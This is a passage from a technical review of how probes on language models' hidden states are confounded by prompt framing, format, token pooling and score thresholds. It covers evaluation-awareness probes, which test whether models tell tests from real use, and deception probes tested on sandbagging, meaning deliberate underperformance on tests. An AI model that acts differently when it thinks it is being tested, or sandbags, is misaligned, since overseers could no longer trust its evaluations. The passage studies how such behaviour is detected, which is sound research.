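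Noël then repeated the experiment on two other families. The correlations ranged from −0.622 to +0.999 for six sizes of Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 for four sizes of OLMo-2. Scores rose with size for 67% of framing pairs in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2, compared with 58% in Qwen2.5. So scores may well have some tendency to rise with size, but even in OLMo-2 a study with one framing pair would have about a one in six chance of finding the opposite.

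Like the scores, the probe directions depended on the framing pair. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions that Noël built from the same framing pair but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995. When the framing pairs differed, the similarity fell to 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. One task was enough to recover a framing pair's direction almost exactly (0.9925), so adding tasks could hardly improve the estimate.

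### How much of the variance belongs to the model

A framing that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the difference between models. Suppose models A and B score 0.20 and 0.25 under one framing and 0.10 and 0.15 under another. Both scores are 0.10 lower under the second framing, but B leads by 0.05 each time. But if A scores 0.20 under the first framing and 0.10 under the second, while B scores 0.10 and then 0.20, the choice of framing determines which model scores higher. Both models average 0.15 in this case, and so do both framings. All the variation comes from how models and framings are paired, which statisticians call an interaction.

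Generalizability theory, a set of methods from psychological testing, measures how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. The model's share is the variance between the models' averages over all framings and test prompts, after correcting for the noise those averages inherit from everything else. Framings and test prompts get their shares in the same way. The interaction between model and framing is what remains of each model's average under each framing after subtracting what the model and the framing would predict separately. The same subtraction gives the interaction between model and test prompts, and any variation still unexplained is the residual.

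Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the total variance. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and test prompts. Noël also measured how consistent the order of the models was across the 36 framing pairs, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order every time). The result was 0.066, compared with a median of 0.740 in simulated data with real differences between models.

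These variances determine how reliably a study can rank models:

reliability = V_m / ( V_m + V_mf / k + V_mt / n + V_r / (k n) )

Here V_m is the variance between models, V_mf the interaction between model and framing, V_mt the interaction between model and test prompts, and V_r the residual. The study uses k framings and n blocks of test prompts. A reliability of 1 means that a new study with different framings and test prompts would rank the models the same way, and 0 means that the ranking carries no information about the models. The formula omits the separate effects of framings and test prompts because they shift every model's score by the same amount.

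Noël's figures imply that V_mf is about 47 times V_m. With one framing, k is 1 and the denominator is at least V_m + 47 V_m, so the reliability can't exceed about 0.021, however many test prompts the study uses. It was already 0.018 with one block of test prompts. Adding framings shrinks the V_mf term, and in Noël's design it would eventually raise the reliability to 0.541. A related study, *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), divides the interaction variance by the sum of that variance and the model's own variance. A ratio near one means that the measurement describes a particular pairing of model and instrument and gives little information about the model itself. The corresponding ratio from Noël's figures is about 0.98.

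Noël estimates that a defensible comparison needs about nine framings to reach the conventional reliability target of 0.80. This assumes that the models really differ by as much as the published scores suggest. Manek's scores for these four models span 0.102, but their averages over Noël's 36 framing pairs span only 0.023. With differences that small, adding framings can't raise reliability to 0.80 unless the study also adds test prompts. In OLMo-2, where the models differed more, the same formula gave ten framings without the assumption. Nine could still be too few, because the 36 pairs reuse the same 12 texts and so are not independent. A calculation that treats the two kinds of text separately gives a requirement of 56 evaluation texts.

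All of these numbers are rough because so few models were tested. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to the safety scores of five models and got a reliability of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Noël's estimate of the model's share, 0.8%, comes from four models and has no interval. The share was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, so it would be unwise to quote any of the three as a constant. But in every family the interaction between model and framing was larger than the difference between models, which is enough to make a comparison with only one framing unreliable.

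### What the test prompts give away

Of the 400 test prompts, the "testing" half are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" half are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier on only the words in the prompts, without a language model, and it reached an AUC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "choices" were associated with the tests, and "write", "message" and "me" with the user requests. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.595. A direction that responds to multiple-choice layout could therefore score well on these prompts without representing anything about tests. This doesn't prove that the published probes work that way, because the word classifier learned from the test prompts' own labels and the probes did not.

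Noël found the null score using the questions from which Manek had built the probe directions. Each question had two answers, one standing for evaluation and the other for deployment. For each question, Noël randomly chose whether to swap the two, and the resulting meaningless directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values.

Even the outcome of this control depended on the prompt. Manek's notebook contains two prompt layouts, one using the system message and the other the user's turn, and does not record which produced the published scores. With the system message layout, one of the four Qwen2.5 models beat its null score by two standard deviations. With the user's turn layout, two other models did. The 7B model's published score of 0.190 was below its null score in both layouts (0.220 and 0.203).

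Noël found that other unreported choices mattered too. Anyone repeating the published procedure has to guess which layers to search, whether to truncate long prompts, whether to include blank tokens in the average and how to encode line breaks. Noël tried 12 versions that all fitted the description, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other factor in that analysis. At one point in the project, changing how line breaks were encoded reversed the sign of a main result.

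When Noël reanalysed the published results, the upward trend across 15 models mostly survived a correction for choosing the best layer, with its correlation falling from +0.600 to +0.561. Noël could not run the stricter test with meaningless directions, because it required the study's contrastive prompts and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Manek's main claim was that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow, but resampling the test prompts moved the best layer by 26% of the model's depth in the median case and by as much as 83%, so the data can't show whether the shift is real. The case for leaving out Qwen 2.5 also looks weaker. If its small models scored highly because they had seen the benchmark, they should do so under any framing, but they outscored the larger ones under only 18 of the 36 pairs.

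Noël also attributes the opposite trends in the two studies to framing, which goes further than the evidence. Both studies describe a set of 203 contrastive questions that goes back to the same earlier work by Jord Nguyen and colleagues, so they probably used the same wording. They used different models and may have used different layouts. The experiment shows that a change of framing is enough to reverse a trend, but it doesn't show what caused the opposite trends in these two studies.

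The study is also limited because Noël wrote all the framings, and they differ in meaning as well as wording. A model halfway through a job for a user is in a different situation from one in a private chat, so the directions may capture different contrasts instead of noisy versions of the same one. Noël replies that the published correlations lie within the range of the 36 pairs, so the framings are no more varied than those researchers use. That is a fair defence of the range, but the size of the interaction still depends on which framings Noël chose.

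Building a probe from more uniform prompts does not remove confounds from the test prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its probe from 16 short pairs, with openings such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In each of the six models, the probe at the best layer reached an AUC above 0.7. But the test set compared real conversations from WildChat with questions from an honesty benchmark, so a probe that responded to the style of benchmark questions could still have scored well.

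### Format, purpose and source

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's format (benchmark or conversation) from its purpose (testing or ordinary use) by using four groups of prompts, one for each combination. Tests in benchmark format came from three public datasets, and user requests in conversational format came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For user requests in benchmark format, a language model rewrote requests as benchmark questions, for example by making them multiple choice. Tests in conversational format used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark.

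One probe was trained only on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, as in most earlier work. The other was trained on a balanced set of all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. Both probes used hidden states from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations.

| Prompts | Usual training | Balanced training |
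| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test items | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The probe with the usual training classified prompts by their format rather than their purpose. Tone had almost no effect. The probe still classified user requests as deployment after the language model had rewritten them in formal academic prose without the benchmark layout. Prompt length can't explain the result either, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training groups.

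The balanced probe's good results may come from recognising the source datasets. All the deployment prompts, including the rewritten ones, came from ShareGPT, and none of the evaluation prompts did. Rewriting a request changes its layout but is supposed to keep its content, so topics typical of ShareGPT would remain. The language model wrote all the rewritten questions, so its style could also identify them. The opening line of a dialogue is easy to distinguish from a request to a chatbot. The random split put the same sources in both the training and test sets, so recognising them would have been enough to produce the results in the second column.

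One result in the study supports this suspicion. Devbunova also gave the probes 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks that neither probe had seen in training. Although these prompts come from tests, both probes classified every one as deployment. The model itself may represent them as real requests, since many are worded that way. A cleaner check would leave out whole datasets during training, then test the probe on benchmarks and user conversations from new sources.

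Format affects models' answers as well as probe results. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 32 models to classify Devbunova's prompts. Two models that had scored above chance on an earlier set of chats fell to about chance on the prompts that separate format from purpose. Gemma-2-9B's AUC dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama-3.1-8B's dropped from 0.644 to 0.491.

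In a related experiment, Nayan and colleagues also found that a single change could help one model and hurt another. When they added a statement to the system prompt that the model was in a test, the AUC fell for 21 of 35 models and rose for the other 14. The changes ranged from −0.102 for Phi-4 to +0.077 for Llama-3.2-3B, which moved the gap between those two models by 0.179. Probes on the models' hidden states were much steadier and kept an AUC above 0.98 under rewrites that pushed the models' answers below chance. However, a stable probe score is reassuring only if the probe isn't relying on a cue that the rewrites left in place.

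### Does the problem extend to factual knowledge?

The effect may be smaller for factual knowledge. In Noël's experiment, the framing defined the contrast, so changing the deployment text changes the distinction the probe learns. A probe trained on true and false statements can use the same framing for both classes, because a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true whatever text surrounds it. But the framing can still change how clearly a model's hidden states separate true statements from false ones, and the size of that change can differ between models.

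In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) tested six methods for detecting questions that a model can't answer reliably. One was a classifier trained on the model's hidden states to predict whether it knows the answer. They ran the classifier on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic benchmark, then made small changes to the prompts and ran it again. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the classifier's prediction stayed the same.

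| Change to the prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra spaces | 80 | 75 | 78 |
| Typing errors | 80 | 77 | 78 |
| Answer options in a new order | 81 | 86 | 61 |
| One solved example added | 56 | 59 | 63 |

Extra spaces changed the verdict on 20% to 25% of the questions. Reordering the options affected OLMo-2 far more than Llama, although the two reacted almost equally to typing errors. Across four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, consistency rose slightly with size for one method and stayed flat or went up and down for others.

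A summary score can hide this. For Mistral, the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of detected gaps that are real with the share of real gaps that are detected, was 0.64 on the original prompts and averaged 0.68 after the first three kinds of change. The classifier was about as accurate as before, but on a partly different set of questions. A list of facts that model A knows and model B doesn't could therefore change considerably with the prompt, even when both models' overall scores stay about the same.

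Zhao and colleagues blame the detection methods, but the models' answers were also unstable. When the options were reordered, Mistral gave the same answer on only 69% of the questions that the classifier judged it to know under both orders. If a model is right with one order and wrong with another, a detector whose verdict also changes may be accurate. Some of the inconsistency also comes from thresholds. For a method that asks the model to state its confidence, the automatic procedure sometimes picked a threshold of 0.98, which rejected nearly every answer, or 0.01, which accepted nearly every answer. These threshold choices would not affect an AUC.

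*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) comes closer to the comparison that matters here, because it measures AUC on the same medical facts in different styles. The researchers paired each of 500 exam questions with a correct and an incorrect answer, and a language model rewrote them in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, the shorthand of clinical notes, and casual internet writing. For each of four models, they trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in textbook style, then tested it on other questions in all four styles. They also tested the probes on 84 questions that real patients had posted online.

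The table gives the AUCs. The middle column is each model's textbook score minus its average loss on the other three styles.

| Model | Textbook style | Average of the other styles | Patients' own questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.733 | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.768 | 0.683 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.695 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.680 |

In textbook style, Qwen2.5-7B leads Gemma-2-2B by 0.062. The two are level on average across the other styles, although the medical facts are the same. On the patients' own questions, Qwen leads by 0.153 and has the highest score of all. Models lost between 0.064 and 0.126 outside textbook style. These losses differ by about as much as the models' textbook scores do, so a ranking based on textbook questions alone would be fragile.

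The order of the models is uncertain even within one style. With 100 questions in the textbook test, the 95% intervals for Qwen (0.74 to 0.85) and Gemma-2-2B (0.67 to 0.79) overlap. The patients' questions differ from the exam questions in more than style, so the last column combines the effects of several changes. A model may also do worse on clinical shorthand because it can't follow the abbreviations. This is a real weakness, but it is little evidence of whether the model has stored the medical fact.

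Changing the source of the questions lowered the AUC of Mishra and colleagues' original probes more than changing the style did. The AUC fell by 0.12 on questions from MMLU's medical subjects and by 0.21 on questions from an Indian entrance exam, compared with 0.095 for the change of style. Training probes on some medical specialties and testing them on others lowered it by only 0.03 on average. Unlike in Devbunova's experiment, layout did not explain the drop on the Indian exam. When the researchers rewrote 100 of its questions in the layout of the training questions, the AUC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559. By elimination, they suspect the way the exam's incorrect answers were written.

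Training on a mixture of styles recovered some of the lost performance. Without adding training questions, a probe trained on all four styles gained an average of 0.061 on the three styles missing from the textbook probe's training data, and lost at most 0.03 on textbook questions. For clinical notes, the hardest style, the gain was 0.122 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.127 for Llama-3-8B. The models and their knowledge were unchanged, so this part of the gap between styles came from the probe's training data.

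## Can the form of the response create a difference?

Probes often read hidden states from a model's response, and models write differently. When asked for the capital of Australia, one model might reply "Canberra" while another discusses several cities, warns against guessing Sydney and then gives the same answer. Both models know the fact, but a probe that averages hidden states over the whole response covers almost only the answer in the first case and mostly other text in the second.

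### From many tokens to one score

A response of T tokens has T hidden states at each layer, which the researcher has to turn into one score. Some studies use only the last token or the tokens that spell out the answer. Others take the average, which researchers call mean pooling:

h̄ = ( h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T ) / T

A linear probe gives the same result whether it scores this average or scores every token and averages the scores. Each token in a response of T tokens has a weight of 1/T, so a four-token answer has 80% of the weight in a five-token response and 4% in a 100-token response.

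Suppose only the four answer tokens carry a signal, and their scores average one standard deviation higher in correct responses than in incorrect ones. If the noise in each token is independent, averaging over a response of T tokens reduces the noise as well as the signal, and the separation between the two classes is s = 4/√T. The earlier formula, AUC = Φ(s/√2), then gives 0.90 for five-token responses and 0.61 for 100-token ones. The terse model leads by 0.29 although both models' answer tokens are equally informative. If the noise instead shifts every token's score in a response equally, averaging can't reduce it, and the AUCs are 0.71 and 0.51.

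Real responses are less extreme because the hidden states of later tokens can hold information about earlier ones, so the answer's share of the information can differ from its 4% share of the average. The signal still depends on position. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* reports that information about correctness is strong immediately after the prompt, weakens as the response goes on and peaks again at the answer tokens. It rises once more towards the end but stays below that peak.

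Reading a fixed position doesn't remove the problem, because chat templates end a turn with different markers. The fourth token from the end may be a word in one model and formatting in another, so *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends choosing positions with the template in mind. A probe applied at the wrong position can also produce high-confidence predictions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that probes trained on last tokens do this on words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence has made any claim.

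The pooling rule can change how models rank. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) trained detectors for hallucinations (false content) on long factual responses written by three models. A small network turned each hidden state into 256 features. The detector then either averaged each feature over the tokens or took its maximum, which preserves a strong reading from a single token. The table gives AUCs for responses of up to 1,024 tokens.

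| Model | Average length in tokens | Mean pooling | Max pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 391 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 922 | 0.728 | 0.849 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 983 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

The 8B model leads Mistral by 0.123 with mean pooling but by only 0.012 with max pooling. Mistral is slightly behind the 70B model with mean pooling and 0.061 ahead with max pooling. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the 70B model wrote the longest responses but gained much less from max pooling than Mistral did. The scores for the two larger models are unreliable because their training sets contained only 69 and 35 hallucinated responses.

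No pooling rule is best for everything. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), taking the maximum of the token scores lowered the AUC for truthfulness by up to 0.10 compared with reading the last token. Averaging also lowered the AUC for truthfulness, but not for the sentiment of reviews, which is spread over the whole text. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), however, found that averaging over the response was most robust on data unlike the training data. A researcher may therefore have a good reason to choose the rule that makes the comparison most sensitive to length.

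Pooling also affects the layer at which a signal seems to arise. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that, at layer 0, an error-detecting probe had an AUC of about 0.91 with mean pooling, while one that read the last token was near chance. The two probes' best scores on Qwen2.5-3B were almost the same, at 0.986 and 0.991. A study would need to use the same pooling rule for both models to claim that one recognises errors in earlier layers than the other.

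### One template, two opposite effects

A blog experiment from September 2026 tested response form and pooling together. The researcher first trained probes to tell deceptive responses from honest ones in five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three datasets from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. On new examples from the training dataset, each model's mean AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91. The probes failed to transfer to the other datasets, where the mean AUC across 30 tests was 0.468.

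Probes trained on role-playing dialogues did worst on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Their AUCs ranged from 0.157 to 0.273, so they mostly ranked deceptive responses below honest ones. The role-playing data was free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses followed a multiple-choice protocol with reasoning and tags. The researcher suspected that averaging over the whole response made the probes sensitive to this change of format.

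The follow-up used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 912 sandbagging responses. The researcher replaced each response with "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the answer originally selected. Of the two probes trained on role-playing dialogues, one used the average over the whole response and the other used the average over the last four tokens.

| Tokens averaged | AUC, original responses | AUC, fixed template | Change |
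| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. After the researcher corrected an error in how the code split the training dialogues, the difference was still 0.395.

Neither probe became useful, since both AUCs with the template are below 0.5. The template also removed the reasoning that had identified a response as sandbagging, so any remaining separation had to come from the selected answer or from text before the response, such as the instructions. Instructions can affect the model's activations on later text. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes could identify which instruction a model had received from activations averaged over an inserted response that gave no answer.

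The researcher doesn't claim that format caused the original reversal. The experiment used only one template, which changed the wording, length and content together, and each pooling rule had its own probe. A score based only on which dataset a question came from reached an AUC of 0.946, so the probes may have used the source to make their predictions. The same pattern appeared within each source, but some of those groups were tiny. The final test covered only one model, from the same family as one used in the exploratory work, and the interval doesn't include variation from retraining the probes.

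In exploratory runs with whole-response averaging, the template raised the AUC of Llama-3.1-8B but had almost no effect on Gemma-2-9B. Using the template for both models would therefore have changed the gap between their AUCs.

### How much the visible text predicts

If wrong responses look different from right ones, a probe can score well just by detecting the difference. Villuri and colleagues found this when they asked models to write logical conclusions themselves, instead of only judging whether conclusions were valid. As a baseline, they predicted correctness from ten visible features of the answer's length, format and completeness.

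Two language models graded the conclusions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the ten visible features reached an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for probes on hidden states. Adding the hidden states to the visible features did not improve the AUC, because the models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text.

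The grading method also mattered. An automatic keyword-overlap rule marked 15.7% of the answers correct, while strict grading by the language models marked 5.5% correct. A longer answer has more chances to contain the right keywords, so the rule's labels partly depend on form, and a probe that can detect form will predict them. With these labels, the probes reached 0.856 on logical structures absent from their training data, and the ten visible features reached 0.870. Testing on new structures can't expose this artefact because the same rule produced the test labels.

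Even before the model started its answer, four measures of the question's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every hidden-state probe. Villuri and colleagues argue that a probe's success in this design can't demonstrate hidden knowledge, because the visible text already explains that success. They don't conclude that the hidden states contain no knowledge.

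The cue can also be stronger in one model than in another. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that response length alone often matches or beats elaborate hallucination detectors, because hallucinated responses tend to be longer. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tests models that interpret chest X-rays, length predicted hallucinations with an AUC of 0.782 across all models and 0.908 for one of them. Probes that detected only length would rank such models by how much longer their mistaken responses are than their correct ones.

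Giving every model the same benchmark text doesn't necessarily remove surface cues. TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, now pairs each of 790 questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier without the questions, using only six features of each answer: whether it opened with a negation, number of negations, hedging, word count, average word length and vocabulary variety. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 68.9%. About 25% of the correct answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the incorrect ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592.

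On HaluEval QA, a hallucination benchmark, the same six features reached 0.973. The benchmark's hallucinated answers average 11.2 words, and its accurate answers average 2.3. On either benchmark, a probe could score well above chance without using any facts, and two models' scores could differ because one model encodes negation or length more clearly.

Namjoo and colleagues removed the TruthfulQA pairs that contributed most to the cues, which left 476 pairs and an AUC of 0.528. They also tested classifiers built on several language models with 131 new questions on which the cues pointed to the wrong answer. After training on the full benchmark, the classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B got 26.7% right and the one built on SmolLM2-1.7B got 42.7%. After training on the cleaned version, they got 45.0% and 63.4%. The cues had misled both classifiers, but cleaning the data did not remove the gap between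 them.

### Each model's own words, or one text for all

Researchers can probe each model on its own responses, using the hidden states from when the model generated them. This design is suited to detecting a particular model's mistakes, but a gap between two models' probe results could come from the length or layout of their responses, or from how obvious their mistakes are.

Giving both models the same text keeps the words, length and labels the same, so if one model still scores higher, its writing habits can't be the reason. But the probe now measures whether a model's hidden states distinguish true from false content in text it reads. That can't show whether the model would have produced the right answer itself, or whether it was unsure while writing. The text may also suit one model better, for example if a related model wrote it. Averaging over tokens may also give the same words slightly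 different weights in each model, because one model might split a name into two tokens and another into five.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had four models read the same 2,700 responses, which other models had written from supplied passages. For each model, a probe that averaged over the response tokens at a middle layer predicted whether a response contained anything the passages didn't support. The probes' AUCs ranged from 0.879 for a model with 3 billion parameters to 0.894 for one with 14 billion. Response length alone reached an AUC of 0.712 on the question-answering part, but this cue was the same for all four models. The similar scores don't mean that the models know equally much about the world, since the passages supplied the facts.

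Researchers can also combine the designs by having each model read both its own responses and the other's. If the same gap appears between the two sets of responses whichever model reads them, the form or content of the responses is the likely cause.

### Truth directions in conversations

Even a fixed text must be presented in some format, and a direction that separates true from false statements in one format may not separate them in another. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a truth probe trained on bare statements, with no chat template, can perform poorly in chats.

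Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, investigated where such transfer breaks down. They turned 5,202 true and false statements into short scripted chats and read the last hidden state in two models with 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on statements or on one kind of chat worked well on other chats that ended with the claim, but poorly when small talk followed it. The researchers had centred the hidden states separately for each format and topic, so a uniform shift in scores does not fully explain the failure.

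Ending every chat with the same request, to judge whether the chat contained a lie, improved transfer considerably but slightly lowered accuracy on some short chats. A request to count letters also improved transfer, though by less, so part of the benefit came from making all the texts end the same way.

Asking a fixed question after the response has a similar purpose. *Did you lie?* (2026) asks the model whether it lied and reads the hidden state at its yes-or-no answer, so the length of the response no longer determines the weights. The choice of question still has some effect. Median balanced accuracy, which gives lies and honest responses equal weight, was 0.82 for "did you lie" and 0.79 for two questions about honesty and truthfulness. These alternatives did better than "did you lie" on Qwen 3.5 4B and worse on DeepSeek-V3.2.

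Earlier turns of a conversation can reverse a truth direction even when the probe is always applied to a one-word answer. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions followed by either answer, and trained a probe to recognise the factual one. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* reports that the probe's ranking of the two answers reversed when they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data to get a more robust direction.

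The new probe still failed after conversations in which the model's side claimed to be conscious or preached about chakras. It kept working on basic science questions, but on questions about the topic of the conversation it ranked false answers above true ones. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The effect on the hidden states was similar whether the researchers replayed a script by another model or let Gemma write its own side of the conversation about consciousness. It was much weaker after a conversation that contained an explicitly fictional story.

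Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversal to role-play, not to a change in knowledge. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. The effect was strongest in the largest model, somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model, and small in the 4-billion-parameter one. After such a conversation, a probe could make the largest model look the least knowledgeable because it had adapted most to its role.

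### When form carries knowledge

An effect of form can reflect what a model knows, so it isn't always an error. Hedging may reflect a model's uncertainty, and Namjoo and colleagues point out that a negative answer is often the right one to a question about a misconception. Removing everything that correlates with form could therefore remove some of the knowledge the researcher wants to measure.

*The First Token Knows* (2026) estimates a model's confidence from the first token of its answer and finds that longer answers tend to have lower confidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correlations between length and confidence for three models were between −0.13 and −0.16. They shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04 after an adjustment for whether the answers were correct, so they arose mainly because wrong answers tended to be longer and have lower confidence. On TriviaQA, however, correlations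 of −0.18 and −0.17 remained after the adjustment for two of the three models, so correctness didn't fully explain the connection there.

A model that expresses uncertainty more often doesn't necessarily know more facts. Suppose two models get exactly the same questions right. Model A hedges in 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, while model B never hedges. A score based only on hedging predicts A's mistakes with an AUC of 0.85 and B's with an AUC of 0.5, even though the models know the same facts. A evidently has some information about which of its answers are unreliable, but B may have the same information and not express it in its responses.

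A probe can help distinguish these possibilities if it tests for differences that the text doesn't show. If B's hidden states separate right from wrong answers of the same length and style, on questions of similar difficulty, B also has information about its reliability, but its text doesn't show it. If they don't, B may lack that information, or the probe may be too weak to detect it.

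## When is a gap in apparent knowledge only a gap in calibration?

An accuracy gap between two models is only a gap in calibration if both rank right answers above wrong ones equally well but use different score thresholds to choose between answers. The same kind of gap can occur between a probe and the model it reads. Researchers can't distinguish a badly placed threshold from ignorance by accuracy alone, so they have to examine the scores used to choose the answers.

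### Why probes seemed to know more than models

By 2023, several studies had reported that probes were slightly more accurate on factual questions than the models' own answers, and some researchers compared this to lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested that explanation on two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, science exam questions from SciQ and true or false claims from CREAK. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the answer to which each model gave the higher probability and for a linear probe on its last layer.

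| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL, own answer | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J, own answer | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between probe and model by confidence. They called a disagreement "deception" only when the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many mistakes. In most other disagreements, the probe or the model was unsure. The probes were also much better calibrated than the models. Sometimes the two did well on different questions, so a weighted average of their probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six cases.

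The probe had an advantage because it learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. They used only one prompt template per experiment and thought a better one probably existed for CREAK. Both models scored close to 50% on CREAK, which could mean they knew very little or gave nearly every claim the same answer. The AUC of the margin would distinguish these possibilities.

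### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues measured that AUC on a test of 1,200 logical conclusions, and Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of them. The test has 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas, and each of the 600 resulting proofs has one valid and one invalid conclusion. The model also accepted another 503 invalid conclusions generated by fixed rules, and it still always answered YES when the researchers reversed the order of the two options.

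The model's margins were all positive and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 proof structures, tested it on the other, and repeated this for each structure. The fitted threshold was about 2.93 and raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the threshold gave the same accuracy without any labels, but it relies on knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

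The table compares three sizes of Qwen3. In free-form answering, the model can write anything, and a response without YES or NO counts as wrong. In forced choice, the model's answer is whichever of the two words it assigns the higher probability.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free-form accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
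| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In forced choice, the 4B model leads the 0.6B model by 42 points. When each model is given its own fitted threshold, the lead falls to 12 points. About 30 points of the gap therefore came from the small model's threshold, and the rest reflects a real difference in how well the models' margins rank the conclusions.

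The 8B model trails the 4B model by 8 points in free-form answering but leads by 2 in forced choice, because 113 of its 1,200 free-form responses contained neither YES nor NO. Of the rest, 93.7% were correct. A fitted threshold on the margin avoids this separate problem too, since it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

### How an offset hides a good ranking

A simple model reproduces these results for Qwen3-0.6B. Suppose that the margins of valid and invalid conclusions both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that their centres are a distance s apart. If the midpoint between the centres lies d above the threshold, then

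accuracy = ½ [ Φ( s/2 + d ) + Φ( s/2 − d ) ].

The first term is the share of valid conclusions that get a YES, and the second is the share of invalid ones that get a NO. Villuri and colleagues measured a separation of s = 1.72 in the small model's margins, which gives an AUC of 0.888 by the formula AUC = Φ(s/√2). The table shows how accuracy changes as the offset grows.

| Offset d | AUC | Accuracy |
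| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.888 | 80.5% |
| 1 | 0.888 | 70.6% |
| 2 | 0.888 | 56.3% |
| 3 | 0.888 | 50.8% |
| 4.6 | 0.888 | 50.0% |

The best possible accuracy, 80.5%, is very close to the 81.0% that the fitted threshold achieved. An offset of 2 or 3 is enough to bring accuracy near chance, so the model's actual offset was far larger than needed to hide the ranking.

The approximation is worse for the 4B model. Its measured separation of 3.74 would imply an AUC of 0.996 and a best accuracy of 96.9%, but the observed values were 0.979 and 92.7%, so its margins evidently don't follow two normal distributions with equal spread. The general point holds for any distribution.

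### What moves the threshold

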